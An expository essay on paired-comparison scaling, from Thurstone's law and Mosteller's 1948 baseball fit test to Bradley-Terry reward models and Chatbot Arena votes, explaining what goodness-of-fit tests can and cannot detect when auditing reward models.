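# Testing models of human judgment: what paired-comparison scaling offers the audit of reward models

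## How paired comparisons become scores, and what the scores assume

The method of paired comparisons measures qualities for which no instrument exists, such as the seriousness of a crime or the helpfulness of a chatbot's answer. A rater looks at two items and says which has more of the quality. A statistical model then turns many of these choices into a numerical score for each item. The American psychologist Louis Thurstone gave the method a general theory in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927).

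Companies that build large language models now use nearly the same mathematics. They ask people which of two answers to a prompt is better, and train a neural network, called a reward model, to give each answer a score that accounts for those choices. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. If the scores summarise the judgments badly, this training pushes the language model in the wrong direction. Psychologists have had ways to check how well scores summarise judgments since the 1920s, but they designed them for small sets of items and patient raters.

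### Thurstone's law

People who compare the same two items on different occasions do not always make the same choice, and Thurstone treated this inconsistency as the raw material of measurement. An item, he supposed, makes a slightly different impression each time someone looks at it. A handwriting specimen usually seems about so good, and now and then a little better or worse. The impressions scatter in a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and the item's score is the value at the peak. In any one comparison the rater picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. If two items lie far apart on the scale, the weaker one seldom comes out ahead; if they lie close together, it often does. So the proportion of choices carries information about distance:

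S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the scores, σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads of the two impressions, and r is the correlation between them, which is positive if, for example, a generous mood lifts both. The term x₁₂ is the observed proportion converted to standard deviations of the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions. If the scores are already known, dividing their difference by that standard deviation and looking up the result in a normal table gives the predicted proportion of choices for item 1.

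Thurstone, in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, did this with crimes. He had 266 University of Chicago students pick the more serious offence in each of the 171 pairs that nineteen offences make. Seduction got a score of 2.273 with a spread of 0.438, and forgery a score of 1.562 with a spread of 0.613. With r at zero, dividing the difference in scores, 0.711, by the spread of that difference, 0.753, gives 0.94, which predicts that 83% of students would judge seduction more serious. The actual figure was 82%. The scores matched the students' choices less well for homicide and rape. Although 56% judged homicide worse, rape got the higher score, because the scores also depend on how each offence compared with the other seventeen. Thurstone allowed that unreliable data might be the reason. With 266 raters, 56% is about two standard errors from an even split, so chance is a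 borderline explanation.

The full law has more unknowns than the data can determine, since every pair might have its own correlation. Thurstone therefore listed five cases, each simpler than the last. Most later work uses Case V, which assumes that all spreads are equal and all correlations are zero. The square root then becomes a constant, and the score difference is 1.4142 times x₁₂, in units of the common spread. Mosteller (1951) later showed in *Remarks on the method of paired comparisons* that the correlations need only be equal, which makes the assumption much easier to believe.

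The assumption of equal spreads is harder to justify. Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling" and wrote that nobody should assume equal spreads without an experimental test. An example from his *Equally Often Noticed Differences* shows how the assumption can distort the scores. Suppose impressions of B spread one and a half times as widely as impressions of A, and impressions of C spread one and a half times as widely as those of B. Suppose also that raters prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time. Case V gives two equal gaps, but the second is actually one and a half times the first. Thurstone also thought the bell curve needed testing, writing in *A Mental Unit of Measurement* that it "is not blindly assumed. It is tested for."

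### The Bradley-Terry model

The other standard model has a separate origin. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, according to a survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Each item has a positive strength, and the probability that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. An item's score is the logarithm of its strength, which puts the model in this form:

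P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The log-odds of A beating B equal A's score minus B's. Only differences between scores have meaning, because adding ten to every score leaves the log-odds unchanged.

Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. The odds are 7 to 3 and 3 to 2. Because score differences add, the odds multiply, so the model predicts that A beats C with odds of 7/3 × 3/2 = 3.5 to 1, or a probability of 77.8%. This prediction doesn't require anyone to have compared A with C.

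Given the same 70% and 60%, Case V predicts 78.2%. Telling the two predictions apart by experiment would take more than forty thousand comparisons of A with C. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, show why the models come so close. Both follow from Thurstone's idea that impressions vary. If the variation is normal, the result is Thurstone's model, and if it follows the slightly lopsided Gumbel curve, the result is Bradley-Terry. For most purposes the choice between them is one of convenience, and evidence against one is usually evidence against the other.

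If raters then compare A with C directly and A wins only 65% of the time, the result counts against the model, but how heavily depends on the number of comparisons behind each rate. With 100 comparisons of each pair, the mismatch is about 1.7 standard errors, allowing for uncertainty in the 70% and 60% rates as well. That is below the usual threshold of two. With 200 comparisons of each pair, it is about 2.5. With only one comparison of each pair, the model can't be tested, because every observed rate is 0 or 100%.

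Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, generalizes this check by proving that Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce the choice rates exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. In the example, the log-odds are 0.847 from A to B, 0.405 from B to C and −1.253 from C back to A, which sum to zero up to rounding. If A beat C only 65% of the time, the last value would be −0.619 and the sum would be about 0.63.

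Software will fit scores to data that break this rule without giving a warning. One of Xing's examples works out to A beating B 60% of the time, A beating C 60% of the time, and B beating C 88% of the time. A wins both of its match-ups, but a Bradley-Terry fit with equal numbers of comparisons ranks B first, because B's many wins over C outweigh its losses to A. More data of the same kind would make the score estimates more precise without correcting the ranking.

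### From scores to a reward model

A sports league needs only one score per team, but a reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared, to prompts that nobody has written yet. Its scores are therefore the outputs of a network, r(x, y), where x is the prompt and y the answer, instead of numbers fitted separately for each item. The network is usually a language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. Training only that layer would be ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two answers' features, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

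Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a network of this kind on people's choices between pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They likened its output to the Elo ratings of chess players. They also added a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, reasoning that people make some mistakes however obvious the right choice is. The model therefore cannot predict a preference above 95%.

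The standard loss for language models omits this allowance. It appears in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, and for a single comparison it is

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen answer) − r(x, rejected answer) )

where σ is the Bradley-Terry curve that converts a score difference into a probability. Training adjusts the network to make the average loss small, which is the same as making the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the network scores A and B equally, the loss is 0.693 whichever answer the rater chose. If it puts A ahead by 0.847, the loss is 0.357 when the rater chose A and 1.204 when the rater chose B. Over ten choices of which seven went to A, the average is lowest at a lead of exactly 0.847, the logarithm of 7/3. The old scaling model is still there inside the network's training.

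The zero point is also still arbitrary. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, so adding any constant to the scores of all answers to that prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the zero is arbitrary separately for each prompt. If an answer to a medical question scores 2.1 and a poem scores 1.4, the medical answer is not necessarily the better of its kind. The InstructGPT developers shifted all scores by one constant so that human-written answers averaged zero, but a single constant cannot set the zero for every prompt.

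The language model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO trains the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty, with a weight usually written β, keeps the language model near its starting point. In the basic version of this objective, ideal training multiplies the starting odds of producing answer A over answer B by e^(score difference/β). For the example's score difference of 0.847, that factor is 7/3 when β is 1 and about 4,800 when β is 0.1.

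That arithmetic is relevant to a disagreement about how accurate the scores need to be. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model need only put answers in the right order, so any method that preserves the order could replace Bradley-Terry. They are right about systems that generate several answers and keep the one with the top score. Under the penalised objective, though, the sizes of the gaps between scores also matter. Training with a reward model that ranks every pair correctly but makes the gaps too large will produce a different language model.

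### The assumptions

Four assumptions stand behind the use of one score per item:

- Goodness of fit: the choice proportions that the scores imply match the ones that raters actually produced.
- Transitivity: if raters usually prefer A to B and B to C, they also usually prefer A to C.
- One-dimensionality: every comparison turns on the same single quality.
- Interchangeable raters: any rater could stand in for any other, because they differ only by random error and have no lasting differences of taste.

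These can come apart. Items with unequal spreads, like those in the 71% example, can satisfy the last three and still fit Case V badly. Transitivity tends to fail when one-dimensionality does, for instance when accuracy decides one comparison and tone decides the next; *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives this as the usual source of cycles in human preferences. But several qualities can also combine into perfectly transitive choices, so an absence of cycles does not establish a single dimension. (Transitivity itself comes in stricter and looser grades, and Bradley-Terry implies a strict one.)

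The assumption about raters is the easiest to miss because the model can fit perfectly even when the assumption is false. The 70% preference for A could mean that every rater wavers and picks A seven times in ten, or that 70% of raters always pick A and the rest always pick B. A population in which each person has a fixed ranking can produce all three figures, 70%, 60% and 77.8%. Sun and colleagues derive Bradley-Terry for reward models this way, assuming that each rater is consistent and that raters are drawn at random. The score gap between A and B then reflects the size of the majority that prefers A, and a developer who treats the other 30% as mistakes will train the language model to override a minority.

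Thurstone saw the difficulty when he moved from one observer judging many times (his Case I) to a group whose members each judged once (Case II). He thought this was safe if the group "is not split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features of the items. Pairwise choices may not be enough to find such a split. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices from a mixed group cannot identify the mixture of preferences behind them, and that identifying it requires raters to rank three or more answers at a time.

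Scores that pass all four tests can still be wrong about quality. Raters in a hurry may miss that a fluent answer is misleading, and so split evenly between two answers when one is far better. Xing calls such a comparison "hard because hidden", to distinguish it from one that is hard because the answers really are close. The Bradley-Terry model gives both the same small score gap. A consistent preference for familiar formats is worse for an auditor, because it can fit the model exactly. Thurstone had the same reservation about his study of crimes, which measured how serious students judged each crime to be, since the students might be quite mistaken.

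### Two layouts of data

Most of the classical tests were developed for a panel, in which an identified group of raters judges every pair. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, Thurstone asked 239 undergraduates which of two nationalities they would rather associate with. Twenty-one nationalities make 210 pairs, and he repeated 21 of them, so each student made 231 choices and the panel made about 55,000. Case V reproduced the observed proportions with an average error of 3.0 percentage points. As a baseline for that error, the observed proportions for the repeated pairs changed by 1.9 points between the first and second appearance.

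Thurstone also used the full table to check the model's error item by item. The average error was largest, at 6 points, for comparisons involving Jews. About 15% of the students were Jewish and prejudice against Jews was common among the rest, so he suspected that opinions formed two separate peaks instead of the single bell curve that Case V requires. This would mean that the raters were not interchangeable, as the model assumes.

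Sun and colleagues contrast reward data with data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between the answers of two language models. In Chatbot Arena the items are the models, and 130 of them had accumulated over 1.7 million comparisons, more than 26,000 per model. In typical reward data the items are single answers, and each is compared once, with one other answer, so N answers give N/2 comparisons. The comparison graph, in which items are points and compared pairs are lines, therefore splits into thousands of separate pieces, each with two points and one line. No piece contains a loop, so Xing's condition holds trivially. Only the reward model's network connects the pieces, by giving similar scores to answers that it represents in similar ways.

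InstructGPT used a slightly richer design, in which each of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to a prompt at a time. Each ranking expands into 6 to 36 pairs. These pairs form many loops, but a ranking cannot place A above B, B above C and C above A, so the format rules out the cycles that a transitivity test looks for. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, but we cannot tell from that figure alone how much of the disagreement came from inconsistent raters and how much from raters with different preferences.

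Even when a dataset has several judgments per pair, researchers sometimes discard some of them. MultiPref, a public dataset, has four judgments on each of 10,461 pairs of answers, from a pool of 227 raters. *ResponseRank* (2025) kept one of the four at random for training, "to simulate typical RLHF data collection" (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), by contrast, needed at least two judgments per pair, so it discarded pairs judged by only one rater, which made up most of the comparisons in one of its datasets.

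Outsiders often cannot tell which rater made which choice, and for many models they cannot see the choices at all. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), no open model has yet been released with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected the data, and the leading companies treat such data as a competitive advantage.

With only one judgment per pair, an auditor can still check calibration by gathering all the pairs, across prompts, for which the reward model predicts a preference of about 78%, and seeing whether raters chose the favoured answer in about 78% of them. This tests the fit on average, but it cannot detect a cycle among particular answers or a lasting difference between two raters. Detecting those requires a panel of raters who all judge the same pairs. Five answers to one prompt make ten pairs, so twenty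 raters who judge all ten make 200 judgments, before any repeats. A developer could instead collect 200 judgments on 200 different prompts, which is probably a better use of the money for training a network.

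## The 1948 baseball season: the first goodness-of-fit test for Thurstone's model

Case V reproduced Thurstone's nationality data with an average error of 3.0 percentage points, but an average error doesn't show whether chance alone could have produced it. Mosteller devised a test that does, and in 1951 he illustrated it with the 1948 season of baseball's American League. His items were the league's eight teams, which form 28 pairs. Each pair played about 22 games, for a total of roughly 600. The winner of a game doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the teams, so the example shows how the test works without the complications that raters introduce.

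### From 28 win rates to one number

The test compares the teams' actual win rates with those implied by their fitted scores. Philadelphia won 18 of its 22 games against St. Louis, or 81.8%. Mosteller converted each win rate into standard deviations of the normal curve (here 0.908) and averaged a team's values to get its score. Cleveland scored highest at 0.292, followed by Boston (0.272), New York (0.258), Philadelphia (0.115), Detroit (0.017), St. Louis (−0.268), Washington (−0.311) and Chicago (−0.374). The unit is the standard deviation of the difference between two teams' performances, so the factor of 1.4142 in Thurstone's formula drops out.

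He then worked backward from the scores to expected win rates. Philadelphia's score exceeds St. Louis's by 0.382, which a normal table converts to an expected win rate of 64.9%. At that rate, Philadelphia would have won about 14 of its games against St. Louis, but it won 18.

The significance of four extra wins depends on how much results vary by chance over 22 games, which in turn depends on the true win rate. If a team's true chance of winning each game is 50%, its observed rate has a standard deviation of 10.7 percentage points. At 90%, the standard deviation is 6.4 points. To reduce this dependence, Mosteller used a transformation developed by the statistician R. A. Fisher, which replaces each proportion p with the angle whose sine is √p. The variance of that angle, in degrees, is close to 821/n for almost any true proportion, where n is the number of games. For 22 games, the standard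 deviation is 6.1 degrees. Philadelphia's 81.8% becomes 64.75 degrees and the expected 64.9% becomes 53.67, a gap of 11.08 degrees, or 1.8 standard deviations. No other pair had a larger gap, and one gap of that size among 28 pairs is not unusual.

The test statistic adds up the squared gaps for all the pairs:

χ² = n · Σ(θ″ − θ′)² / 821

Here θ″ is the fitted angle and θ′ the observed one. The squared gaps between them for 1948 add up to 551.40, and dividing by 821/22 gives a test statistic of 14.78. If Case V is true, this statistic follows a chi-square distribution with 21 degrees of freedom, because Mosteller fitted seven score differences to 28 win rates. It should average 21 and exceed 32.7 in only 5% of seasons. Between 80% and 90% of such seasons would fit worse than 1948 did.

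### A fit that was too good

When Mosteller looked at more baseball data, he found the agreement "usually too good rather than not good enough". A possible reason he gave was that each win rate mixes home games with away games. If a team wins 75% of its home games against an opponent and 25% of its away games, its overall rate is 50%, but its number of wins varies less than it would over 22 even contests, with a variance of 3n/16 instead of n/4. The test divides by the larger variance, so if every pair of teams were like this, the statistic would average about 16 instead of 21.

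Mosteller mentioned calculations supporting this explanation but did not print them. But the explanation works only if the home advantage is large. If win rates are 60% at home and 40% away, the variance falls by only 4%, which is too little to notice in a statistic that averages 21.

Whatever the cause in baseball, a chi-square far below its degrees of freedom suggests that the comparisons of each pair were not repetitions of the same trial. A developer could produce the same effect by taking half the judgments on every pair from programmers and half from teachers. If the two groups prefer different answers, the fixed quota makes the overall rates vary less than they would if judges were drawn at random, and the scores seem to fit better than they should.

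### What the test can detect

A pass is only informative if a wrong model would probably have failed. Mosteller worked out the odds for three items that lie close together, so that every true rate is near 50%. He supposed that one of the three rates differs by an amount Δ from what the other two imply. Fitting hides part of the error, because the scores shift until each of the three rates misses by only Δ/3. The chance of rejection then depends on the ratio

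Δ / (√3 · σ), where σ² = 1/(4n)

The test rejects the model 16% of the time at a ratio of 1 and 84% of the time at a ratio of 3. With 48 judgments per pair, √3 · σ is 0.125, so an error of 0.125 in one proportion (say 62.5% where the model implies 50%) gives a ratio of 1. An auditor would catch that error only 16% of the time, when the test already rejects a correct model 5% of the time. Because the ratio grows with the square root of the number of judgments per pair, catching the error half the time takes about 184 judgments per pair, and catching it 84% of the time takes 432.

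A wrong curve is even harder to detect. When A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, Case V predicts that A will beat C 78.2% of the time and Bradley-Terry predicts 77.8%, a difference too small for any panel of realistic size to detect. Mosteller didn't mind, since he regarded normality as "more in the nature of a computational device than anything else". *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) agrees that the two fitted models are usually very similar in practice. Their predictions differ more for lopsided pairs. If A beats B and B beats C 90% of the time each, C should beat A once in 193 comparisons under Case V and once in 82 under Bradley-Terry. That could matter to someone who uses a reward model to estimate how rarely raters would prefer a terrible answer.

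Unequal spreads sometimes inflate the statistic, but Mosteller warned that the test will probably miss a single item with an unusual spread if its score is near the average. One could instead estimate a separate spread for every item, which takes 2k − 2 adjustable numbers for k items. Four items would need six, as many as they have pairs, so testing this version of the model requires at least five items. Mosteller called the problem "hopeless" if the correlations may vary too, because the model then has more adjustable numbers than the table has entries.

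The test is best at detecting a lack of one-dimensionality, the failure Mosteller most wanted to detect. When different comparisons depend on different qualities, distances along the scale no longer add up, and the statistic rises.

A recent test that builds on this one found a much worse fit for basketball. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, also square the gaps between fitted and observed results and weight them by the number of games, but their method is for outcomes that come in degrees, such as a margin of victory. They analysed nine seasons of the NBA, with 30 teams in each. The test rejected the hypothesis that one score per team is enough in all nine seasons, with p-values below 0.001 in eight of them and 0.045 in the other. Cycles were common, though the teams involved kept changing. A team involved in cycles one season had a 51% chance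 of being involved in them the next, compared with 39% for other teams. Lasting clashes of playing style would probably produce more continuity than that. The test also assumes that each team's strength stays the same all season, so injuries and trades may account for some of the misfit.

Singh and Davidov's simulations can help in deciding how to distribute comparisons among pairs. In one, they put a single weak cycle in data on 30 items. They gave about thirty pairs, including the three in the cycle, ten or twenty comparisons each, and the remaining pairs two or three on average. A test on all the pairs detected the misfit 11% of the time, because the hundreds of thinly sampled pairs added noise and almost no information. Restricting the test to pairs with at least ten comparisons raised the detection rate to 68%.

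### When the same people judge every pair

The formula treats the 28 win rates as independent samples. That is reasonable for ball games, but in a typical panel every rater judges every pair. Bock (1958), in *Remarks on the Test of Significance for the Method of Paired Comparisons*, showed that this makes the errors correlated, and that Mosteller's test, which ignores the correlation, tends to accept Case V when it is false.

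Suppose the same panel compares three items, A, B and C, and happens to include too many people who like A. This raises A's rate against both B and C. A higher score for A accounts for both errors, so they leave no gap between fitted and observed rates. Independent samples would have produced errors in different directions, which the scores cannot account for. The chi-square distribution allows for errors of that kind, so the statistic comes out too small when the same panel judges every pair.

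The raters' consistency determines how much too small the statistic is. At one extreme, each rater answers every pair from a complete mental ranking of the items. If those rankings are random, the statistic averages one third of its degrees of freedom, regardless of the number of items. With three items, a test that should reject a true model 5% of the time then rejects it less than 0.1% of the time. The chance of detecting Mosteller's error of 0.125 with 48 raters drops from 16% to about 5%.

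Since the correlation makes the statistic smaller, a rejection from a panel is still believable, but a pass is not reliable evidence that the model fits. This caution applies to Thurstone's data on crimes and nationalities, because his students judged all the pairs. Bock addressed the problem by setting bounds on the size of the correlation effect, which gives a valid test in some cases.

Some later methods model the correlation directly. Cattelan (2012) reviews them in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* and gives an example in which 303 students in Vienna compared six universities for a term abroad. In one of several solutions that fit equally well, impressions of Barcelona and Milan had a correlation of 0.72 and impressions of Paris and St. Gallen had a correlation of −0.50, whereas Case V assumes that all the correlations are equal.

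Even treating a student's whole set of 15 choices as a single observation doesn't lead to a simple test of fit. There are 32,768 possible sets, or over 14 million if "no preference" is allowed as an answer. With 303 students, almost none of them occur, and the table is so sparse that the usual statistics no longer follow a chi-square distribution. Researchers have to simulate the distribution instead, or test the model on two or three comparisons at a time.

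### Random rankings with a near-perfect fit

Many researchers skip the significance test and report a descriptive index of fit, which can be badly misleading. The psychologist William Revelle demonstrates this in R Documentation's *Thurstone Case V scaling*, the help page for a function in his software. The code generates 100 random rankings of five items, converts them to pairwise choices and fits Case V. Revelle describes the fit as "practically perfect", "even though the data are meaningless".

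The index is 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared residuals to the sum of squared data. When raters choose at random, every proportion is near 0.5 and contributes about 0.25 to the sum of squared data. With 100 raters, chance moves a proportion by about 0.05, so predicting 50% for every pair leaves a squared residual of about 0.0025, a hundredth as much. That prediction would therefore give an index of about 0.99 without fitting anything. Fitting the scores raises the index to about 0.998.

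Case V is true of random choices, with all five scores equal, so the index does not mask a failure of the model on these data. Because the index can be high even when raters see no difference between the items, a separate test is needed to determine whether the scores differ by more than chance.

Personality Project's *A Theory of Data*, a chapter of Revelle's textbook, repeats the point with real preferences among nine vegetables. Thurstone's scores reach a fit index of 0.994, but giving every vegetable the same score already reaches 0.81. A fairer index would measure improvement over that baseline, and the vegetable scores still do well on it, removing about 97% of the error. But random rankings would also average 80% on the fairer index, because each ranking is free of cycles and so is already close to what a single scale can reproduce. The absence of cycles also makes Mosteller's statistic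 too small. It would average about 2 on Revelle's 100 rankings, compared with 6 for independent judgments.

### Counting what is testable

Whether a set of comparisons can test the model at all depends on its comparison graph. In a connected piece of the graph with m items, the scores have m − 1 adjustable differences, since one score can be set to zero. Subtracting these from the number of compared pairs, and adding up over all the pieces, gives

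degrees of freedom = compared pairs − items + connected pieces

This is also the number of independent loops in the graph, as expected from Xing's condition that the log-odds must sum to zero around every loop.

| Design | Pairs | Items | Pieces | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American League, 1948 | 28 | 8 | 1 | 21 |
| Thurstone's nineteen offences | 171 | 19 | 1 | 153 |
| One prompt, five answers, every pair | 10 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
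| One prompt, best of four answers chosen | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| One prompt, two answers | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 10,000 prompts, two answers each | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 0 |

The last row shows the usual layout of reward data. A separate score for each answer fits such data perfectly, no matter what the raters chose or how they decided. Collecting more judgments of the same pairs doesn't change this. For example, if 14 of 20 raters prefer A to B, a score gap of 0.847 reproduces the 70% exactly.

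Fang and colleagues note that a global ranking requires a connected graph. But a connected graph can have no loops, as when A meets B, B meets C and C meets D. Singh and Davidov prove that their statistic is always zero on such a graph, so the data can be used to rank every item but not to test the model.

Picking the best of four answers gives a star-shaped graph, which joins the winner to each of the three losers and has no loops. As Cattelan points out, the separate comparisons never took place, so no inconsistency between them can appear.

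Full rankings are more misleading, because the formula gives them plenty of degrees of freedom. A contractor for InstructGPT who ranked nine answers supplied 36 pairs, which gives 36 − 9 + 1 = 28 degrees of freedom. But a single ranking cannot contain a cycle, because no answer loses to one ranked below it. If software fits a separate Bradley-Terry score to each answer, the gaps between scores therefore grow without limit and the misfit shrinks towards zero. The 28 degrees of freedom would be meaningful only if the contractor had judged the 36 pairs one at a time, or if many contractors had ranked the same nine answers. Even then, Bock's correlation would make the test lenient.

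Testing the model's fit requires repeated judgments of each pair as well as loops. Statistical software usually prints the deviance next to its degrees of freedom. With many judgments per pair, the deviance behaves like Mosteller's chi-square. When each pair has only one yes-or-no judgment, the deviance is twice the total Bradley-Terry loss, and its size depends on how close the contests are.

If a thousand comparisons are all coin flips and the model correctly gives each a probability of 50%, the deviance is 1,386, whichever answers win. If the favourite in each comparison has a 90% chance of winning and the model correctly assigns that probability, the deviance averages 650. Judged against about a thousand degrees of freedom, the first fit looks terrible and the second implausibly good, although both models are exactly right. For the same reason, a reward model's loss on single judgments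 cannot by itself establish that the scores fit.

Singh and Davidov find a similar limit for graded outcomes. When no pair has been compared more than once, testing requires outside information about either the size of the random errors or which items might be in cycles. They consider a principled test for Bradley-Terry and other yes-or-no data an open problem. Their method for large sparse data differs from the one that applies to Chatbot Arena votes.

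### What a shared network adds

A reward model computes all its scores with one set of weights, which restores some of the restrictions that the layout of the data removes. In the simplest version, which Cattelan calls a structured model, an item's score is a weighted sum of its measured features. The number of restrictions is then the number of pairs minus the number of features, rather than minus the number of score differences. With 10,000 separate pairs and a score that depends on five features, there are 9,995 restrictions instead of none.

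An example with academic journals shows what these restrictions test. CRAN's *Bradley-Terry Models in R*, a guide to a software package, treats citations among four statistics journals as contests. Four journals make six pairs, and giving each journal a free score leaves three degrees of freedom. The deviance is 4.293, well under the 5% threshold of 7.81, so one score per journal is adequate. *Bradley-Terry Models in R*, an article on the same software, then replaces the four scores with a single feature, whether a journal is British or American. The deviance rises to 1,139 on five degrees of freedom. The fit is terrible because the feature gives both American journals the same score, when their free scores differ by 2.47, or odds of about 12 to 1.

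The journals have many citations per pair, so both deviances are legitimate tests. Comparing them shows that a Bradley-Terry scale suits these journals, but that nationality is a poor way to compute their positions on it. With ordinary reward data, free scores always fit perfectly, so any misfit must come from the way the network computes scores from text. Such data can't be used to test whether human preferences among the answers fit on a single scale, however large the dataset.

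Counting restrictions also stops working when a large network is tested on its own training data, because the network may have more weights than there are comparisons and can memorise the data. The solution is to test it on comparisons it has never seen. Its scores for these are already fixed, so any comparison can contradict them, although single judgments must still be pooled into groups, as in a calibration check.

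To test both parts, a developer would need new prompts with several answers each and repeated judgments of every pair. The developer could then compare the raters' choices first with free scores, which tests the scale, and then with the reward model's own scores, which tests the network.

The test needs many judgments. An audit with fifty prompts, five answers per prompt, and twenty judgments of each pair of answers to the same prompt would require 10,000 judgments. If one of the ten choice rates for each prompt were off by 12.5 percentage points, the size of error in Mosteller's example, adding the statistics for all fifty prompts would give a test with 300 degrees of freedom that would detect the problem a little less than half the time.

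That figure assumes independent judgments. The developer could come close to independence by never showing a rater two pairs from the same prompt, which largely avoids Bock's correlation. But then no rater could complete a loop, and a cycle in the pooled choices might come from individually consistent raters who disagree with one another.

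## Chatbot Arena votes: a fit test on comparisons of language models

Chatbot Arena has both the loops and the repeated judgments that a fit test needs and ordinary reward data lacks. Each vote counts toward the record of a pair of language models, whatever the prompt was. Visitors can choose either answer, a tie or "both bad". *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) uses a public log of 1.8 million votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 2,650 pairs with an average of 430 votes each. This gives the test about 2,500 degrees of freedom, compared with 21 for the American League of 1948.

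Each score describes a model's average performance over whatever prompts visitors happened to type. A good fit would show that these averages lie on one scale, but the answers to any single prompt might not fit on one.

### Fitting on half the votes, testing on the other half

Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, devised a test for this kind of data. It works for Bradley-Terry, Case V and other models in which the win probability is a fixed function of the score difference. They split each pair's votes into two halves and fit the scores to the first half. They then use the second half to estimate how far the true win rates are from the fitted ones.

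One could simply square the gap between the observed and fitted rate for each pair and add up the squares. But observed rates vary by chance, so the squares add up to something even when the model is exactly right. Suppose A beats C in 65 of the 100 votes in the second half, when the scores from the first half imply 77.8%. The squared gap is 0.0164, of which chance accounts for about 0.0023. Makur and Singh's formula removes the chance part and leaves 0.0141. For each pair it is

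Z(Z − 1) / (h(h − 1)) − 2F · Z/h + F²

where Z is the number of wins in the h votes of the second half and F is the fitted probability. The first term averages exactly the square of the true win rate, whereas (Z/h)² would average slightly more.

Even when the model is true, the total is usually a little above zero, because half the votes cannot determine the scores exactly. To find how large a total should cast doubt on the model, Makur and Singh draw random scores, generate votes from a true Bradley-Terry or Case V model with the same number of votes per pair as the real data, and calculate the total. They repeat this 400 times and use the 95th percentile of the totals as the threshold. The real scores are unknown and may be distributed differently, but the threshold barely changed when they drew the scores from two separate clusters instead of evenly.

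Splitting the votes makes the theory easier to prove but makes the test somewhat less accurate. In simulations with ten comparisons per pair, a version that used all the votes for both steps made fewer errors. An auditor who simulates the threshold anyway could reasonably skip the split.

Makur and Singh also prove how small a departure from the model anyone can hope to detect. They measure the departure by the typical (root-mean-square) gap between the true win rates and the closest rates the model can produce. With n items and k comparisons of every pair, the smallest detectable gap is proportional to

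1 / √(nk)

The noise in each pair's term is proportional to 1/k. The number of pairs grows as n², but independent errors partly cancel, so the noise in the total grows only as n/k. Dividing by n² gives 1/(nk) per pair. This is on the scale of a squared gap, so the detectable gap shrinks as 1/√(nk). No test can improve on this rate when every pair is compared, though the best possible rate for sparser graphs is still uncertain. Halving the detectable gap takes four times as many votes per pair or four times as many items, which makes about sixteen times as many pairs.

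### Nine models pass and twenty-one fail

Makur and Singh ran their test on Arena votes for the models that appeared most often, in sets of 5 to 21. They used at most 200 votes per pair and discarded pairs with fewer than 30. They split each set's votes at random many times. About 10% of the splits exceeded the threshold for small sets, and about 60% did for the set of 21. Bradley-Terry and Case V gave similar results. They conclude that one scale works well for groups of about nine models.

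That boundary depends partly on the amount of data. In their simulations, the threshold was about 0.75n/k for n models with k votes per pair. With 100 votes per pair, a total at the threshold corresponds to a typical gap of 3.1 percentage points for nine models and 1.9 points for 21. A misfit of 2.5 points would usually pass the test with nine models and fail it with 21. With more votes per pair, it might fail with nine models too.

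The percentages are hard to interpret because every split reuses the same votes. If Bradley-Terry were true, 5% of fresh datasets would exceed the threshold, but the share of splits above it for any one dataset could be much higher or lower. So 10% is not evidence of a slight misfit. Makur and Singh interpret the 60% as an estimate of the test's power, and infer a 40% chance that the data lie within normal statistical deviation from Bradley-Terry. Repeated splits cannot give that probability, but they do show how much the result depends on the random split. Two auditors with the same votes on the same 21 models could easily reach opposite conclusions.

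The auditor could turn the 60% into an ordinary p-value by simulating many datasets from the fitted scores and splitting each as many times as the real one was split. The p-value is the fraction of simulated datasets with at least 60% of their splits above the threshold.

### Which answer came first

Makur and Singh treated "A shown first, B second" and "B shown first, A second" as separate comparisons with separate win rates. Bradley-Terry gives A the same probability of winning in either order, so any tendency to favour the first answer counts as misfit.

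A slight preference for the first answer could produce the published pattern even if the scores were perfect in every other respect. If voters split 52 to 48 in favour of the first answer when two models are equally good, every rate misses by two points in one direction or the other, and no choice of scores can correct it. With 100 votes in each order, the test would usually not detect this bias among nine models, but the bias would be about enough to make the scores fail the test among 21.

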